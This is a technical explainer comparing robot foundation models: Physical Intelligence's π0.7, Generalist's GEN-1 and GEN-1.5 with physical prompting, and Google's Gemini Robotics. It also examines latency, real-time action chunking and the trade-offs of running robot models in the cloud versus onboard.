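Ai and colleagues use the term compositional generalization for the ability to combine skills from training in new ways. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the paper, compares this to the ability of a language model that can translate into French and write in the data format JSON. Such a model can produce a French translation in JSON without having seen an example. Earlier robot models could reach for unfamiliar objects but had rarely combined whole skills in this way.

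In the best-known test, the team told π0.7 to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, though the company had not recorded anyone loading an air fryer with a robot. Given just that instruction, the robot made a few false starts and did only part of the job. It did much better when a person coached it with spoken-style instructions, such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer". The same coaching didn't help the older models much, because they couldn't follow it well enough.

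After several coached runs, the team used the coach's instructions to fine-tune a second model, which looks at the scene and writes the next instruction. With this model in place of the coach, the robot could load the air fryer on its own. Ai and colleagues repeated the method on five tasks and found that the robot did roughly as well alone as with a live coach. Nobody had to teleoperate the robot, but a person did have to talk it through the job over several sessions. Coaching is easier than steering two arms, and a customer without a skilled operator could do it. So far there is no public sign that the Pi API offers this method.

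Without coaching, π0.7 could do some shorter jobs. It could press down the plunger of a French press, scoop rice into a rice cooker and wipe a pair of headphones, although the company had not collected data for any of these tasks. To find out where this ability came from, the team retrained the model without the 20% of the robot data that had the most varied tasks. The model became much worse at new short jobs. Removing a random 20% reduced performance far less, so the variety of the data seems to matter more here than the amount.

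Physical Intelligence searched the model's training data for air fryers and, after a lot of searching, found two of its own recordings in which a robot closed one in somebody's home. DROID, a public dataset recorded with a different arm, also contained related material. None of it looked much like the test, but the model had trained on some examples of air fryer baskets and may have learned more about the appliance from the web.

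Ai and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset is so large that they can't be certain which tasks the model has never seen. A related skill could be in the data under another label, or as a small part of another task. As a precaution, they kept recordings of earlier models on these generalization tests out of the training data. They also argue that the question matters less than it seems, because compositional generalization means recombining familiar skills, and the user benefits whether or not the task is new to the model.

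That argument works for a user whose task is made of familiar pieces, but customers can't search the training data, so they can't tell in advance whether theirs is. Ai and colleagues report that tasks from the training data often succeed more than 90% of the time, while new tasks, or familiar tasks on a robot that has never done them, succeed 60–80% of the time. At 70%, a robot that loads an air fryer ten times a day would fail about three times a day.

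The paper shows most of its other results only as charts, without printed values or the number of robot trials, so it is hard to judge the size of the smaller differences. Physical Intelligence ran all of the experiments itself and compared π0.7 only with its own earlier models or its own operators. Black and colleagues had tested π0 against outside models such as OpenVLA and Octo on the same tasks, but there is no such test of π0.7 against GEN-1.5 or Google's models.

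## How do Generalist's models learn a task?

Physical Intelligence builds on Google's vision-language models, while Generalist trained about 99% of GEN-1's parameters from scratch. Generalist hasn't said what the other 1% are. The company calls vision-language training a "crutch" that helps while robotics data is scarce. It is betting that enough recordings of people working with their hands can replace most of what models otherwise learn from the web, and that hardly any of those recordings need to include a robot.

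Florence helped invent VLAs at Google, so he knows what the company is giving up. But no public test has compared GEN-1 with an identical model that began with web training, so the evidence for the bet is indirect. It comes from how the models improved as the data grew.

### Recording people instead of robots

Generalist's pretraining data comes from people who do ordinary jobs while wearing "data hands". These are pincers that record video and fine movements, according to *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*, an April article in Ars Technica. The company's standard gripper has a single degree of freedom, so it can only open and close. *How Generalist uses human demonstration data for robot learning* (Mitchell, 2026) traces the approach to the Universal Manipulation Interface (UMI). In that research project, teams from Stanford, Columbia and the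 Toyota Research Institute had people work with puppet-like grippers that carried GoPro cameras.

A person would fold the towel using a pair of these grippers. They wouldn't need a robot, so they could do it in their own laundry room, and they would feel the cloth pull against the grippers. Many teleoperators can't feel what the robot touches, which slows them down, and a model trained on their recordings learns the same slow pace. RAI Institute, a robotics research organization, reports that people with handheld grippers can do many tasks at close to their natural speed after a little practice.

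The recordings can also include movements that a robot can't copy, because a person's arm doesn't move like a robot's. For example, someone might fold the far edge of the towel by leaning over the table, which a robot bolted to that table can't do. Teleoperation avoids this problem because the robot itself makes every recorded movement. Handheld grippers are also clumsier than bare hands, so some jobs are hard to record.

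Recordings can also leave out force. When someone loosens a stuck bolt, the wrench stays still while the torque builds, so the video shows nothing happening. A model that learned only from the video might put the wrench on the bolt and never pull hard enough. RAI Institute builds force sensors into its own handheld gripper for this reason. It is developing that gripper as its preferred way to collect data, so it isn't a neutral judge of the method, but that makes the drawbacks it lists more believable. Generalist describes its recordings as sensor data plus movements, and hasn't said whether the sensors measure force.

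The big advantage of handheld recording is scale, although an hour of it probably teaches a model less about a particular robot than an hour of teleoperating that robot does. By November 2025, Generalist had 270,000 hours (about 31 years) of recordings from thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces, according to its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*. It was adding more than 10,000 hours a week, equivalent to 250 people recording for 40 hours each. Physical Intelligence had taken six months to collect its first 10,000 hours.

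### GEN-0 and the case for more data

This approach works only if models keep improving as they train on more recordings. GEN-0, which Generalist introduced that November, was mainly a test of this. The company trained versions of several sizes and measured how well each could predict the next movement in a task missing from its training data. Versions with 1 billion parameters soon stopped improving, no matter how much more data they received, which Generalist calls ossification. Versions with 6 and 7 billion parameters continued to improve.

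The team then took copies of the model that had pretrained on different amounts of data and fine-tuned them on 16 sets of tasks, such as building with Lego and packing fast food. More pretraining reduced the prediction error on all 16. For a given task, the error followed a power law:

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

L is the error after fine-tuning, D is the number of recorded movements in the pretraining data, and D_c and α are constants that the team fits to the results for that task. A power law makes progress predictable, but each equal reduction in error takes more data than the last. If α were 0.1 (an invented value), doubling the data would cut the error by about 7%, and halving the error would take about a thousand times as much data.

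A lower prediction error doesn't guarantee that a robot finishes more jobs, because an error of two millimeters hardly matters on a towel but can ruin a Lego joint. So Generalist also ran blind comparisons on real robots, and more pretraining raised the success rates. The gains from pretraining were large with only 5.6 hours of task-specific data, but the highest success rates, up to 99% in some cases, came from combining the full pretraining data with more than 550 hours of task-specific data. In late 2025, a highly reliable robot still needed a lot of recordings of its own tasks.

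Generalist also concluded that the quality and variety of data matter more than its volume. It compared models pretrained on eight different datasets, some with recordings of set tasks and some in which people did whatever they liked. On the dexterity tasks, the worst model's prediction error was less than 5% above the best one's. The published comparison leaves out the size of each dataset, so outsiders can't check the claim about volume.

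### What GEN-1's 99% means

GEN-1 followed in April 2026, by which time the dataset had passed 500,000 hours. Generalist reported an average success rate of 99% on tasks where GEN-0 had averaged 64%. The averages match the three tasks for which the company published comparisons:

| Task | GEN-0 design, no pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
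| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The step from 19% to 64% is the better evidence for the company's bet, because pretraining is the main difference between those two columns. GEN-1 had more data than GEN-0, but Generalist also added reinforcement learning, guidance from people and new ways of running the model, which is why it prefers to call GEN-1 a system. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of the last 35 points came from the extra recordings.

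Generalist also filmed long runs in which nobody helped the robot. It folded 86 T-shirts in a row, packed more than 100 phones, folded more than 200 boxes, serviced more than 200 robot vacuums and packed blocks more than 1,800 times. In another run, it spent over an hour sorting auto parts into kits.

These runs suggest that the success rate on some tasks was well above 99%. A robot that succeeds 99% of the time, with each attempt independent of the last, has about a 13% chance of getting through 200 attempts without a failure, and about a 1 in 70 million chance of getting through 1,800. But the company chose which runs to show, and it counted consecutive attempts "without intervention", which might not mean every result was perfect. A robot could fold one T-shirt badly and move on to the next without anyone stepping in.

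Generalist uses "mastery" to mean a combination of reliability, speed and improvisation. By improvisation, it means finding a way to recover when something unexpected happens. GEN-1 folded a box in 12.1 seconds, while GEN-0 and Physical Intelligence's π0 both took about 34 seconds on identical boxes. These times cover only the folding itself. π0 was a year and a half old by then, but the newer π\*0.6 took about as long on a similar box. When a washer slipped in GEN-1's gripper, the robot might improvise by putting it down and picking it up again, pushing it partway into a slot to get a better hold, or using its other hand.

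Not every task Generalist tried reached 99%, and the company acknowledged that some jobs would need an even higher rate or more speed to be useful.

#### The hour of robot data

Each of these results took about one hour of robot data. This is a striking figure because the pretraining data contained no robots, so GEN-1 had to learn the robot's body and the task at the same time. (The GEN-0 announcement had mentioned "data collection devices and robots" as sources. Perhaps the robots only recorded data for fine-tuning.)

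The hour may not be all the task-specific data, however. In July, Generalist's *Towards Machines with a Thousand Hands* showed GEN-1 working with tools such as tongs, a whisk and a power screwdriver in place of its usual grippers. Samantha Castellanos, the company's founding mechanical engineer, told Mitchell that for each task, people first recorded between 2 and 80 hours with a handheld version of the tool. The team then trained the model on those recordings, ran it on a robot and collected another 4 to 80 minutes of data there.

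The robot learned to use the tape dispenser from only four minutes of robot data, or about 50 good attempts, and could then use it up to ten times in a row. It couldn't use the power screwdriver until Castellanos trained the model for longer. New tools are harder for the model than familiar grippers, so these figures may not apply to boxes and phones. But a customer who reads "one hour of robot data" should ask how many hours of human recordings come before it.

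### Physical prompting with GEN-1.5

Generalist began pretraining GEN-1.5 at about the same time as GEN-1 and continued for more than eight months because the model kept improving. During that time, the team tested how little fine-tuning the model needed for a new task. The number of gradient steps fell from hundreds to tens and then to one, which led the team to try the model without any fine-tuning.

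The result was physical prompting, in which someone records a demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, such as unzipping a pencil pouch with handheld grippers. Software places the recording's sensor data and movements in the model's context, the stretch of recent input that the model can use. The robot's latest observations fill the rest of the context. GEN-1.5 then outputs movements at 100 steps per second, and the robot tries to unzip the pouch in front of it, which may lie in a different place than in the demonstration. The model doesn't retain the demonstration after it leaves the context.

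Generalist AI's home page now invites people to join a waitlist for GEN-1.5, so applicants should expect to use that model, whichever ways of adapting it they are given.

The context holds 30 seconds. A prompt takes up 3 to 12 seconds, which leaves 18 to 27 for the robot's own observations. Two prompts leave 6 to 24 seconds, and three of the longest wouldn't fit. With only 6 seconds of observations, the robot has no record of what it did ten seconds ago. That hardly matters for a pouch, because the robot can see whether the zipper is open, but it could easily lose count of scoops of coffee.

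Generalist AI tested prompting and very short fine-tuning on the same ten tasks, and also reported a more extreme test with a single gradient step:

| Method | Data for each task | Tasks | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting, no training | One demonstration of 3–12 seconds | 10 | 59% on average |
| 10 gradient steps | 5 minutes, about 50 demonstrations | 10 | 83% on average |
| 1 gradient step | 1 minute | 1 | 66.5% |

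IoT Tech News (2026) lists the ten tasks: twisting the lid off a jar, unzipping a pencil pouch, taking money out of a purse, folding paper, stacking two cups, opening a book, turning a phone over, removing the pad from a vacuum, sweeping up trash with a brush and brushing a cube into a bowl. Most people could do any of them in a few seconds, but they require quite different movements, and the same unchanged model did all of them more or less well.

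The company gives a standard deviation of 10 percentage points for prompting and 9 for fine-tuning, but not the number of attempts. If the standard deviations describe the spread between tasks, the model succeeded between 49% and 69% of the time on many of the prompted tasks. The 66.5% comes from one task, which may have been easy or hard, so it doesn't show that a single gradient step is better than prompting in general. In some cases, prompting did better than one to five gradient steps on the same demonstration data.

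Ten gradient steps is remarkably few, since earlier robot models typically needed tens of thousands to learn a new task. Those ten steps changed the model's weights by less than 0.15%, which Generalist takes as a sign that fine-tuning rearranges what the model has already learned. That may be right, but the high success rate after so little training is more convincing evidence than the small weight change, because ten small steps can't move the weights very far in any case.

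### Why would a demonstration work as a prompt?

Generalist didn't train the model to follow demonstrations. The pretraining data consisted of continuous stretches of activity, without the sudden jump from a recording to a live scene that a prompt creates. The company isn't sure why prompting works, but one of its guesses is that physical work is repetitive. Someone who tightens a bolt often tightens another straight afterward, so a model can predict the next movement well by continuing the pattern of what the person just did. If so, the model would treat the demonstration in a prompt as the first repetition of a task and continue with the next.

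A related guess comes from research on language models. Words in text are "bursty": a rare word tends to turn up several times close together. Researchers have linked this to the models' ability to learn from a prompt. Recordings of physical work may be bursty too.

These guesses are hard to test on a model that took eight months to train. *What Enables In-Context Behavior Prompting for Manipulation?* (Patel, Pekarek and colleagues, 2026) studied the same kind of prompting with much smaller models trained for it. In one simulated test, the model had to copy a new drawing after a single demonstration. For a fixed number of training demonstrations, the model did better when they covered more drawings with fewer examples of each. The error kept falling until the training data had roughly 1,000 different drawings. This fits Generalist's approach, since its recordings cover millions of activities.

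Patel and colleagues also found that a model trained on too little variety can make the wrong movement. They trained a model on just three ways to fold a sweater, then prompted it with a new demonstration of one of them. It folded the right sleeve correctly in all 25 attempts but folded the bottom up in only 15 of 25. In six of the ten failures, it competently folded the right sleeve instead. A version that received written instructions made almost no mistakes. A customer whose task is far from anything in GEN-1.5's data might similarly see the robot smoothly do the wrong thing.

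One difficulty is that a demonstration doesn't show which details the robot should copy. If a person picks up a mug by the handle and puts it on a shelf, the robot might have to use the handle, or it might only have to get the mug onto the shelf. Li, Han and colleagues (2026) call this prompt ambiguity in *In-context Robot Learning Made Simple*. They decided in advance that a robot should copy details such as the order of the steps and the place to grip, and ignore others, such as the person's speed, then built training data to match. On seven new tasks in simulation, their model succeeded 66% of the time with a video prompt and 26% without one. Generalist made no such choices for GEN-1.5, so customers would have to find out by experiment which details the robot copies.

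### Combined prompts, simulated prompts and a banana

The context can hold two demonstrations at once. Generalist's researchers recorded someone unzipping the pencil pouch and, separately, someone taking money out of it. With both recordings in the context, the robot did one task and then the other. It also moved its grippers into position between the tasks, though neither recording showed how. A developer could build a library of short prompts and combine them, as long as they fit in the context.

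For some tasks, a recording from a simulator could also prompt a real robot to do the task, even when the real objects had different sizes and positions from the simulated ones. GEN-1.5's pretraining data included no simulation. In other cases, a person did the task with bare hands in front of the robot's cameras, and the robot repeated it. These examples show that the methods can work, but customers can't judge how reliable they are because Generalist gives no success rates for combined prompts, simulated prompts or bare-hand demonstrations.

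For the best-known demonstration, Generalist fine-tuned the model instead of prompting it, using five minutes of people brushing a block into a bowl. It then gave the robot other tools. The robot used a banana like a brush to sweep the block. With a dustpan, it made quite different movements, lifting the block and tipping it into the bowl.

To check whether the model had seen this before, Generalist searched the written descriptions of 1,891,392 pretraining scenes and found nothing very similar. The search is useful evidence, but it could miss a dustpan that the descriptions left out. Generalist claims only that, to its knowledge, the data has no example of a dustpan used this way. Radical Ventures, an investor in Generalist, made the stronger claim that the model had never seen these tools.

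The robot improvised more when the model had gone through fewer gradient steps. After a single step on the block task, it sometimes removed a sheet of paper that covered the bowl, put the block in and laid the paper back on top. The extra training that makes a robot more reliable may therefore also make it less resourceful, which is awkward for customers. Some models that had learned only to put one block into one bowl also began sorting blocks by color. Generalist had already warned in its post on GEN-1 that such improvisation can be a liability, since the customer decides what counts as success.

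### Is this a "GPT-3 moment"?

Radical Ventures reported that researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Nvidia and other labs had called GEN-1.5 the "GPT-3 moment for robotics", but did not name them. Ted Xiao, who worked on Gemini Robotics at Google DeepMind, said the model reminded him of using GPT-3 for the first time, according to 华尔街见闻's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展*. He also called learning a task from one demonstration a "holy grail" of the field.

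Generalist encourages comparison with GPT-3, which it says averaged about 45% across a broad set of language tasks after one example and up to about 65% after roughly 100. GEN-1.5's scores of 59% and 83% can't be compared with these because they come from completely different tasks. The methods also differ. GPT-3 received all of its examples in the prompt, without training on them, whereas GEN-1.5 reached 83% by training on 50 demonstrations, which wouldn't have fit in its 30-second context. So Generalist has shown a physical version of GPT-3's one-example result, but not of its improvement with many examples in the prompt.

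The tasks are also short and simple, and Generalist acknowledges that prompted skills are more brittle than fine-tuned ones. Nobody outside the company knows how new the tasks were to the model. Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at Nvidia, which has invested in Generalist, was cautiously optimistic but pointed out that the value of a single demonstration depends on how far the task is from the pretraining data. Generalist says only that it didn't put the test tasks into that data on purpose. The data contains more than half a million hours of recordings, which probably include someone opening a jar. The company had also trained GEN-1 to service robot vacuums, so removing a vacuum pad may have been somewhat familiar too.

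No outside group appears to have repeated the GEN-1.5 tests. 华尔街见闻 notes that Generalist hasn't released the model's weights or enough detail for anyone to reproduce it. The closest independent support is for a different model, from researchers at several Chinese universities and the robot maker Galbot. *Any2Act* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 57.5% success on unseen real-world tasks after one demonstration, compared with at most 19.7% for earlier models of this kind.

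That makes it much easier to believe that a robot can learn from one demonstration. It doesn't confirm Generalist's more surprising claim, that the ability appears by itself with enough pretraining, because Ren and colleagues trained their model specifically to follow demonstrations. They used 1.2 million robot recordings totaling about 10,000 hours, a small fraction of Generalist's half a million. If a company can get a similar ability by training for it directly, it may not need as much data as Generalist used.

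The comparison with GPT-3 fairly describes a new way to use a robot model, but it is premature as a claim about what the model can do for a business.

### How this differs from Physical Intelligence's approach

Physical Intelligence relies heavily on recordings from real robots. Its pretraining data therefore covers several robot bodies, which may benefit a customer with a similar robot. Only the final hour or so of GEN-1's training data came from the robot it controls. But Generalist's recordings show people working at close to normal speed, which may help to explain GEN-1's fast box folding. Physical Intelligence also trained π0.7 on first-person videos of people, so the two companies use some of the same kinds of data.

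The companies disagree more sharply about language. Training on web data let RT-2 recognize Taylor Swift. Generalist argues that many movements, such as pressing two Lego bricks together, are easier to show than to describe. Its models also accept written instructions, but the company has published nothing like Physical Intelligence's tests of whether π0.7 follows unusual ones.

An experiment with π0.5 gives Generalist's view some support. When Physical Intelligence left web data out of the main training mixture, the robot still followed instructions 86% of the time on familiar cases, the same as with it. Leaving out the recordings of other robots in many homes reduced this to 66%. But the version without web data still started from a vision-language model, so the experiment didn't test how well π0.5 would have done without any web training.

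Developers would notice the difference between the two companies most in the first hour of work. If the waitlist gives them access to prompting, they could show GEN-1.5 one corner of a towel being folded and see the robot try it within seconds. With Physical Intelligence, they would have to fine-tune a model first. But a laundry that wanted towels folded all day would have to record demonstrations and train a model with either company, because a minute-long demonstration won't fit into GEN-1.5's context, and Generalist's own 99% results came from training on task data.

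## Can a robot be run by a model in a distant data center?

A model in a distant data center can run a robot for many tasks. Physical Intelligence already does this in almost all of its robot evaluations, including making coffee and folding laundry, according to the blog post *The Cloud Ate the Robot* (2026), which cites co-founder Quan Vuong's remarks in Y Combinator's April podcast episode *The GPT Moment for Robotics Is Here* (2026). The main difficulty is delay. By the time the model's answer reaches the robot, the images it was based on are already a little out of date.

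### Where the time goes

With hosted inference, each cycle of folding a towel also includes shrinking the camera images, sending them to a server and receiving the action chunk. Physical Intelligence's *Real-Time Action Chunking with Large Models* (2025) gives the time for each stage. The model ran on a consumer graphics card in the same building as the robots, and a wired network connected it to them.

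| Stage | Fixed robot | Mobile robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shrinking the images | 1.4 ms | 11 ms |
| Network | 6.9 ms | 21 ms |
| Computing the chunk | 97 ms | 97 ms |
| Everything else | 3.0 ms | 9.7 ms |
| Total | 108 ms | 139 ms |

Most of the delay comes from running the model, so moving the model to a data center adds relatively little if the data center isn't too far away. Modal (2026), the cloud company that runs some of Physical Intelligence's models, reports a network overhead of 10–15 ms with servers in the robots' region. A signal typically takes about 50 ms to cross the United States and return.

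The number of control steps a robot takes while waiting for the model's response is the delay divided by the length of one step, rounded down. A robot that acts at 50 Hz takes a step every 20 ms, so it takes 5 steps during a total delay of 100 ms. At 100 Hz, the rate at which GEN-1.5 outputs movements, it takes 10. At either rate, a gripper moving at half a meter per second travels 5 cm during the delay.

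### Why waiting and switching both cause trouble

The robot could hold still while the model computes, which is how Physical Intelligence first ran π0 and π0.5. But if the robot moves for half a second and then waits 100 ms, it spends a sixth of its time standing still. With a delay of 300 ms, that rises to more than a third. The pauses can also cause mistakes, because the demonstrations don't contain them and the model hasn't learned how the arm or the cloth behaves when the motion keeps stopping.

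The model can instead compute the next chunk while the robot is still carrying out the current one, and the robot switches when the new chunk arrives. This removes the pauses but can make the robot jerk. Each chunk starts from fresh random noise, so one may send the gripper to the towel's left corner and the next to the right corner. If the gripper is already moving left when the second chunk arrives, its motors have to reverse within a single step. Averaging the two chunks would again send the gripper to the middle of the towel.

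### Real-time action chunking

In June 2025, Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, introduced a method that makes each new chunk continue the old one. It borrows from inpainting, in which an image model fills in a missing part of a picture to match the rest. With chunks of 50 actions, a 50 Hz robot and a delay of 100 ms, it works like this:

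1. The robot carries out the first 25 actions of the current chunk. The software then sends new images to the model, while the robot continues with the remaining 25.
2. The software predicts how long the answer will take, using the longest of the last ten delays. Here that is 5 steps.
3. It "freezes" the first 5 actions of the new chunk, setting them as targets equal to the 5 old actions that the robot will carry out in the meantime.
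4. The next 20 actions also overlap with the old chunk, but the model may change them. The old plan has a strong influence on the earliest of these and very little on the last.
5. The model generates the final 25 actions, for which there is no old plan.
6. When the new chunk arrives, the robot skips its first 5 actions, which it has already carried out in their old form, and continues from the sixth.

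The model does the filling in during flow matching. In the notation used earlier, A^τ is the unfinished chunk and v_θ is the network's direction. At each step, the software estimates what the finished chunk will look like:

Â = A^τ + (1 − τ) · v_θ(A^τ, o)

It compares this estimate with the old plan Y and multiplies each difference by a weight W:

e = W · (Y − Â)

The weight is 1 for the frozen actions and 0 for the final 25. For the 20 actions in between, it falls from about 0.88 for the first to 0.17 for the eleventh and almost nothing for the last. The software then calculates g, the change to the unfinished chunk that would reduce these differences, and adds it to the usual update:

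A^(τ+δ) = A^τ + δ · (v_θ(A^τ, o) + k · g)

The number k sets the strength of the correction. The team capped it at 5 because stronger corrections made the chunks unstable with only five flow-matching steps. The method needs no retraining, but calculating g raises the model's computing time from 76 to 97 ms, which adds to the delay the method is meant to handle.

#### What happened with longer delays

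The team tested the method with π0.5 on six real tasks: lighting a candle with a match, plugging in an Ethernet cable, making a bed, putting dishes in a sink, and two kinds of laundry folding. They ran each method ten times per task, with the normal delay and, where the robot could still operate, with an extra 100 or 200 ms. The experiment took 480 trials and 28 hours of robot time.

Throughput was measured as the share of a task completed divided by the time taken. Real-time chunking lost no measurable throughput even with the extra 200 ms of delay, while the robot that paused got steadily slower as the delay grew. Averaging the chunks failed completely at both longer delays because the arms shook enough to trigger their own protective stop.

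Real-time chunking also seemed to reduce mistakes. Even after the team subtracted the pauses from the other robot's time, the robot with real-time chunking usually made progress sooner. It had a large advantage at lighting the candle, the only task in which a robot couldn't retry after a mistake.

This is good evidence that a robot can do delicate work with a delay of about 300 ms. But the extra delays were constant, whereas delays on a real network vary. The objects in these tasks, such as a match, also mostly stay where they are until the robot moves them, so a delay matters less than it would with moving objects.

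### Later methods

Physical Intelligence published a replacement six months later. *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (Black, Ren and colleagues, 2025) simulates the delay during training instead of correcting each chunk afterward. The model receives the first few actions of a recorded chunk without noise and learns to generate the rest. Removing the extra calculation cut the total delay on a remote server from 135 to 108 ms. When robots made espresso and built boxes, the two methods had similar success rates and speeds, and both were faster than pausing. In simulation, the new method did better when the delay was two steps or more.

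The developer must choose a range of delays before training. The team trained for delays of up to 10 steps, or 200 ms at 50 Hz. The delay on a slow connection could exceed that. Physical Intelligence hasn't said which method or range the Pi API uses.

Other groups have tried different approaches. *VLASH* (2025) estimates where the robot will be when the new actions start and gives the model that position instead of the current one. A2C2 adds a small network that uses the latest images to correct every action.

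*Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, 2026) compared all four methods in simulation. On a set of robot-arm tasks, the original real-time chunking had the highest success rate without delay, about 75%, but its rate fell to about 20% with a delay of 20 steps. At that delay, A2C2 still succeeded about 58% of the time. VLASH did almost as well, but the test gave it the robot's true future position, which a real robot wouldn't have.

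Physical Intelligence saw no loss at about 16 steps, but it used real robots and a much larger model, so the two results are hard to compare. A2C2's small network might fit on the robot while the large model stays in the data center, but Agouzoul didn't test that arrangement.

### Which tasks tolerate the delay?

A robot can tolerate long delays in tasks where no object moves on its own. In one test on a real two-armed robot, *vla.cpp* (2026) reports 9 or 10 successes out of 10 at every delay tried, up to two seconds.

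Moving objects are much harder. *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) simulated tasks such as placing a bowl on a moving plate and opening the drawer of a moving cabinet. When the target moved at 10 cm per second, a 100 ms delay cut the success rate from 71.5% to 40.5% in one task, but only from 86.5% to 74.0% in another. The target moves 1 cm during the delay, which matters little for dropping something into a wide basket but can ruin a precise grasp. Keeping the robot moving during the computation recovered some of the lost success.

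A hosted service also has to share its computers between customers. In *Action Chunk Scheduling for Batched Robot Policy Serving*, Bansal, He and colleagues (2026) controlled ten real robot arms with π0.5 running on a single server chip. Computing chunks for several robots together makes better use of the chip, but each robot waits longer. Some arms sorted stationary bricks, while others picked moving bricks off a turntable. Late chunks hurt the turntable task more, so giving those robots priority could raise the group's total output by up to 18%. The team found the setup stayed practical with network delays of up to about 50 ms.

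A laundry could therefore probably run its robots from a data center in another state. A factory that picks parts off a fast conveyor would want a much closer server, or a model that runs on the robot.

### When the connection fails

Physical Intelligence hasn't said how many of its early API users had connection problems, or what went wrong. In the example above, the robot has 25 actions left when it sends its images. If no answer comes, it can follow the old plan for another half second before it runs out of actions. Holding still at that point is fine if the robot is folding a towel, but if it is pouring coffee, the coffee keeps flowing.

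Short interruptions can also cause problems. TCP, the protocol behind much internet traffic, delivers data in order, so a lost packet can delay the newer images behind it. Modal and Physical Intelligence built a connection on another protocol, QUIC, to avoid such stalls, but it is unclear whether API customers get the same connection. Dexmal's software retries failed requests, according to Li. For robots that people steer remotely, *TEAR* (2026) describes a more robust arrangement that keeps a VLA on the robot for when the connection gets worse.

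Some safety functions have to work without the network. Suppose someone steps in front of the robot just after it has captured its images. In the example above, the robot captures the next set half a second later and receives the new chunk 100 ms after that, so the model's response takes 0.6 seconds to arrive. In that time, a wheel loader moving at walking pace, about 1.4 meters per second, would travel 84 cm before it started to brake.

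The robot therefore needs its own speed and force limits, sensors to detect people, and an emergency stop that doesn't pass through the server. It also needs a timer that brings it to a safe state when commands stop arriving. For an arm holding something heavy, that means stopping without opening the gripper. *Speculative Policy Orchestration* (2026) proposes a further check on the robot that enforces safety limits on the movements the cloud sends.

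### Running the model on the robot

Running the model on the robot's own computer avoids the network delay, but the model may run more slowly there. *Beyond LLM Serving* (Jung, Moon and colleagues, 2026) measured π0.5's response times on two Nvidia computers designed for robots and on a desktop graphics card. The times below are averages of the slowest response in each trial.

| Hardware | Power | Response time |
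| --- | --- | --- |
| Jetson AGX Orin | 15–60 W | 457 ms |
| Jetson Thor | 70–130 W | 181 ms |
| RTX 4090 graphics card | 450 W | 136 ms |

A mobile robot that runs the model onboard has to power the computer from its battery and get rid of the heat, while a robot bolted to a table can plug into the wall. At 130 W, a Jetson Thor uses about 1 kWh in an eight-hour shift. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026) cites earlier work in which running the model on the robot shortened battery life by up to about 45%. Running the model onboard also requires a computer for each robot, which is idle whenever the robot is. Several robots can share one server.

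Better software is narrowing the gap. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-HWBench*, made π0.5 run 7.2 times faster on a Jetson Thor than the unoptimized version, partly by storing its weights with less precision. (Jung and colleagues had already used one of these optimizations, so their 181 ms wouldn't fall by as much.)

Larger models are better suited to a data center. Jiang, Clemons and colleagues calculated in *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) that a version of π0 with about 17 billion parameters could run only twice a second on a Jetson Thor and about 40 times a second on a B100 data-center chip. These are best-case figures, but the difference is so large that it probably holds in practice. π0.7 with subgoal images already needs five data-center chips, far more than a robot could carry.

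A hosted model is usually the easier choice for a fixed robot with a good connection. A robot in a field with patchy reception, or in a factory that doesn't allow camera images to leave the building, needs a model that runs locally. Its developer could use the open π0.5, or apply for the version of Gemini Robotics that Google designed to run on the robot.

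## How does Google's waitlist differ?

Google's waitlist covers only one of its two kinds of robotics model, the VLA Gemini Robotics, which only partners and selected testers can use now. Any developer can already use the other, the embodied reasoning model Gemini Robotics-ER. How useful it is without the VLA depends a lot on the task.

### Sorting trash with the open model

When Google opened the model, Byrne and Xia gave the example of sorting objects on a table into compost, recycling and trash. The model can look up the local recycling rules with Google Search, find the objects in a camera image and plan which bin each belongs in. It marks each object with a point in the image, given as two coordinates from 0 to 1,000.

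Google's developer guide *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5* shows how the arm is then moved, using the simpler job of putting a blue block into an orange bowl. The model locates the block 727 units down the image and 659 across. The developer's prompt describes three functions, which move the arm to a position, open or close the gripper, and return the arm to its starting position. The model responds with a list of ten function calls that take the arm above the block, down to grip it, up again and over to the bowl.

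In Google's guide, those three functions only print lines such as "moving to coordinates: 163, 427, 15", so the developer would have to write them for a real robot. The first two numbers are distances in the image, not centimeters, so the developer would combine the point with readings from the robot's 3D sensors to find the block in space. Separate planning software would then work out a path for the arm.

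This can be enough for blocks or empty cans. But none of the ten calls checks that the gripper is holding the block. If the block slips out, the arm still moves to the bowl and opens its gripper. The developer could send a new image after each call and ask the model whether the step worked, but this would detect the slip only after the movement had finished. A VLA can correct the movement while it is happening, which matters more for a wet tea bag or plastic film that clings to the gripper.

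In Google's full system, the embodied reasoning model gives the VLA an instruction for each step, and the VLA turns it into movement. Carolina Parada, who leads robotics at Google DeepMind, writes in *Gemini Robotics 1.5 brings AI agents into the physical world* (2025) that the VLA can also reason in words before it moves. When a robot sorts laundry, for example, the VLA might plan to pull a sweater closer so that it is easier to pick up.

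Developers without the VLA have some workarounds. In *Gemini 2.5 for robotics and embodied intelligence*, Graesser and Xia (2025) put ten demonstrations of a task into the prompt of an ordinary Gemini model, and a two-armed robot then packed boxes and folded a dress. They published the code but no success rate. The method resembles Generalist's physical prompting and came more than a year before GEN-1.5.

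A developer could also combine Google's open model with another company's VLA, because Google's model can call any function the developer provides. It could plan the sorting and pass each step to a copy of π0.5 that the developer has fine-tuned on the robot. The developer would have to test how well the two work together.

### Every version since March 2025

Google introduced both models on March 12, 2025, and neither was open at first. Google gave a small group of "trusted testers" access to the embodied reasoning model and partnered with the humanoid maker Apptronik, according to *Gemini Robotics brings AI into the physical world* (Parada, 2025).

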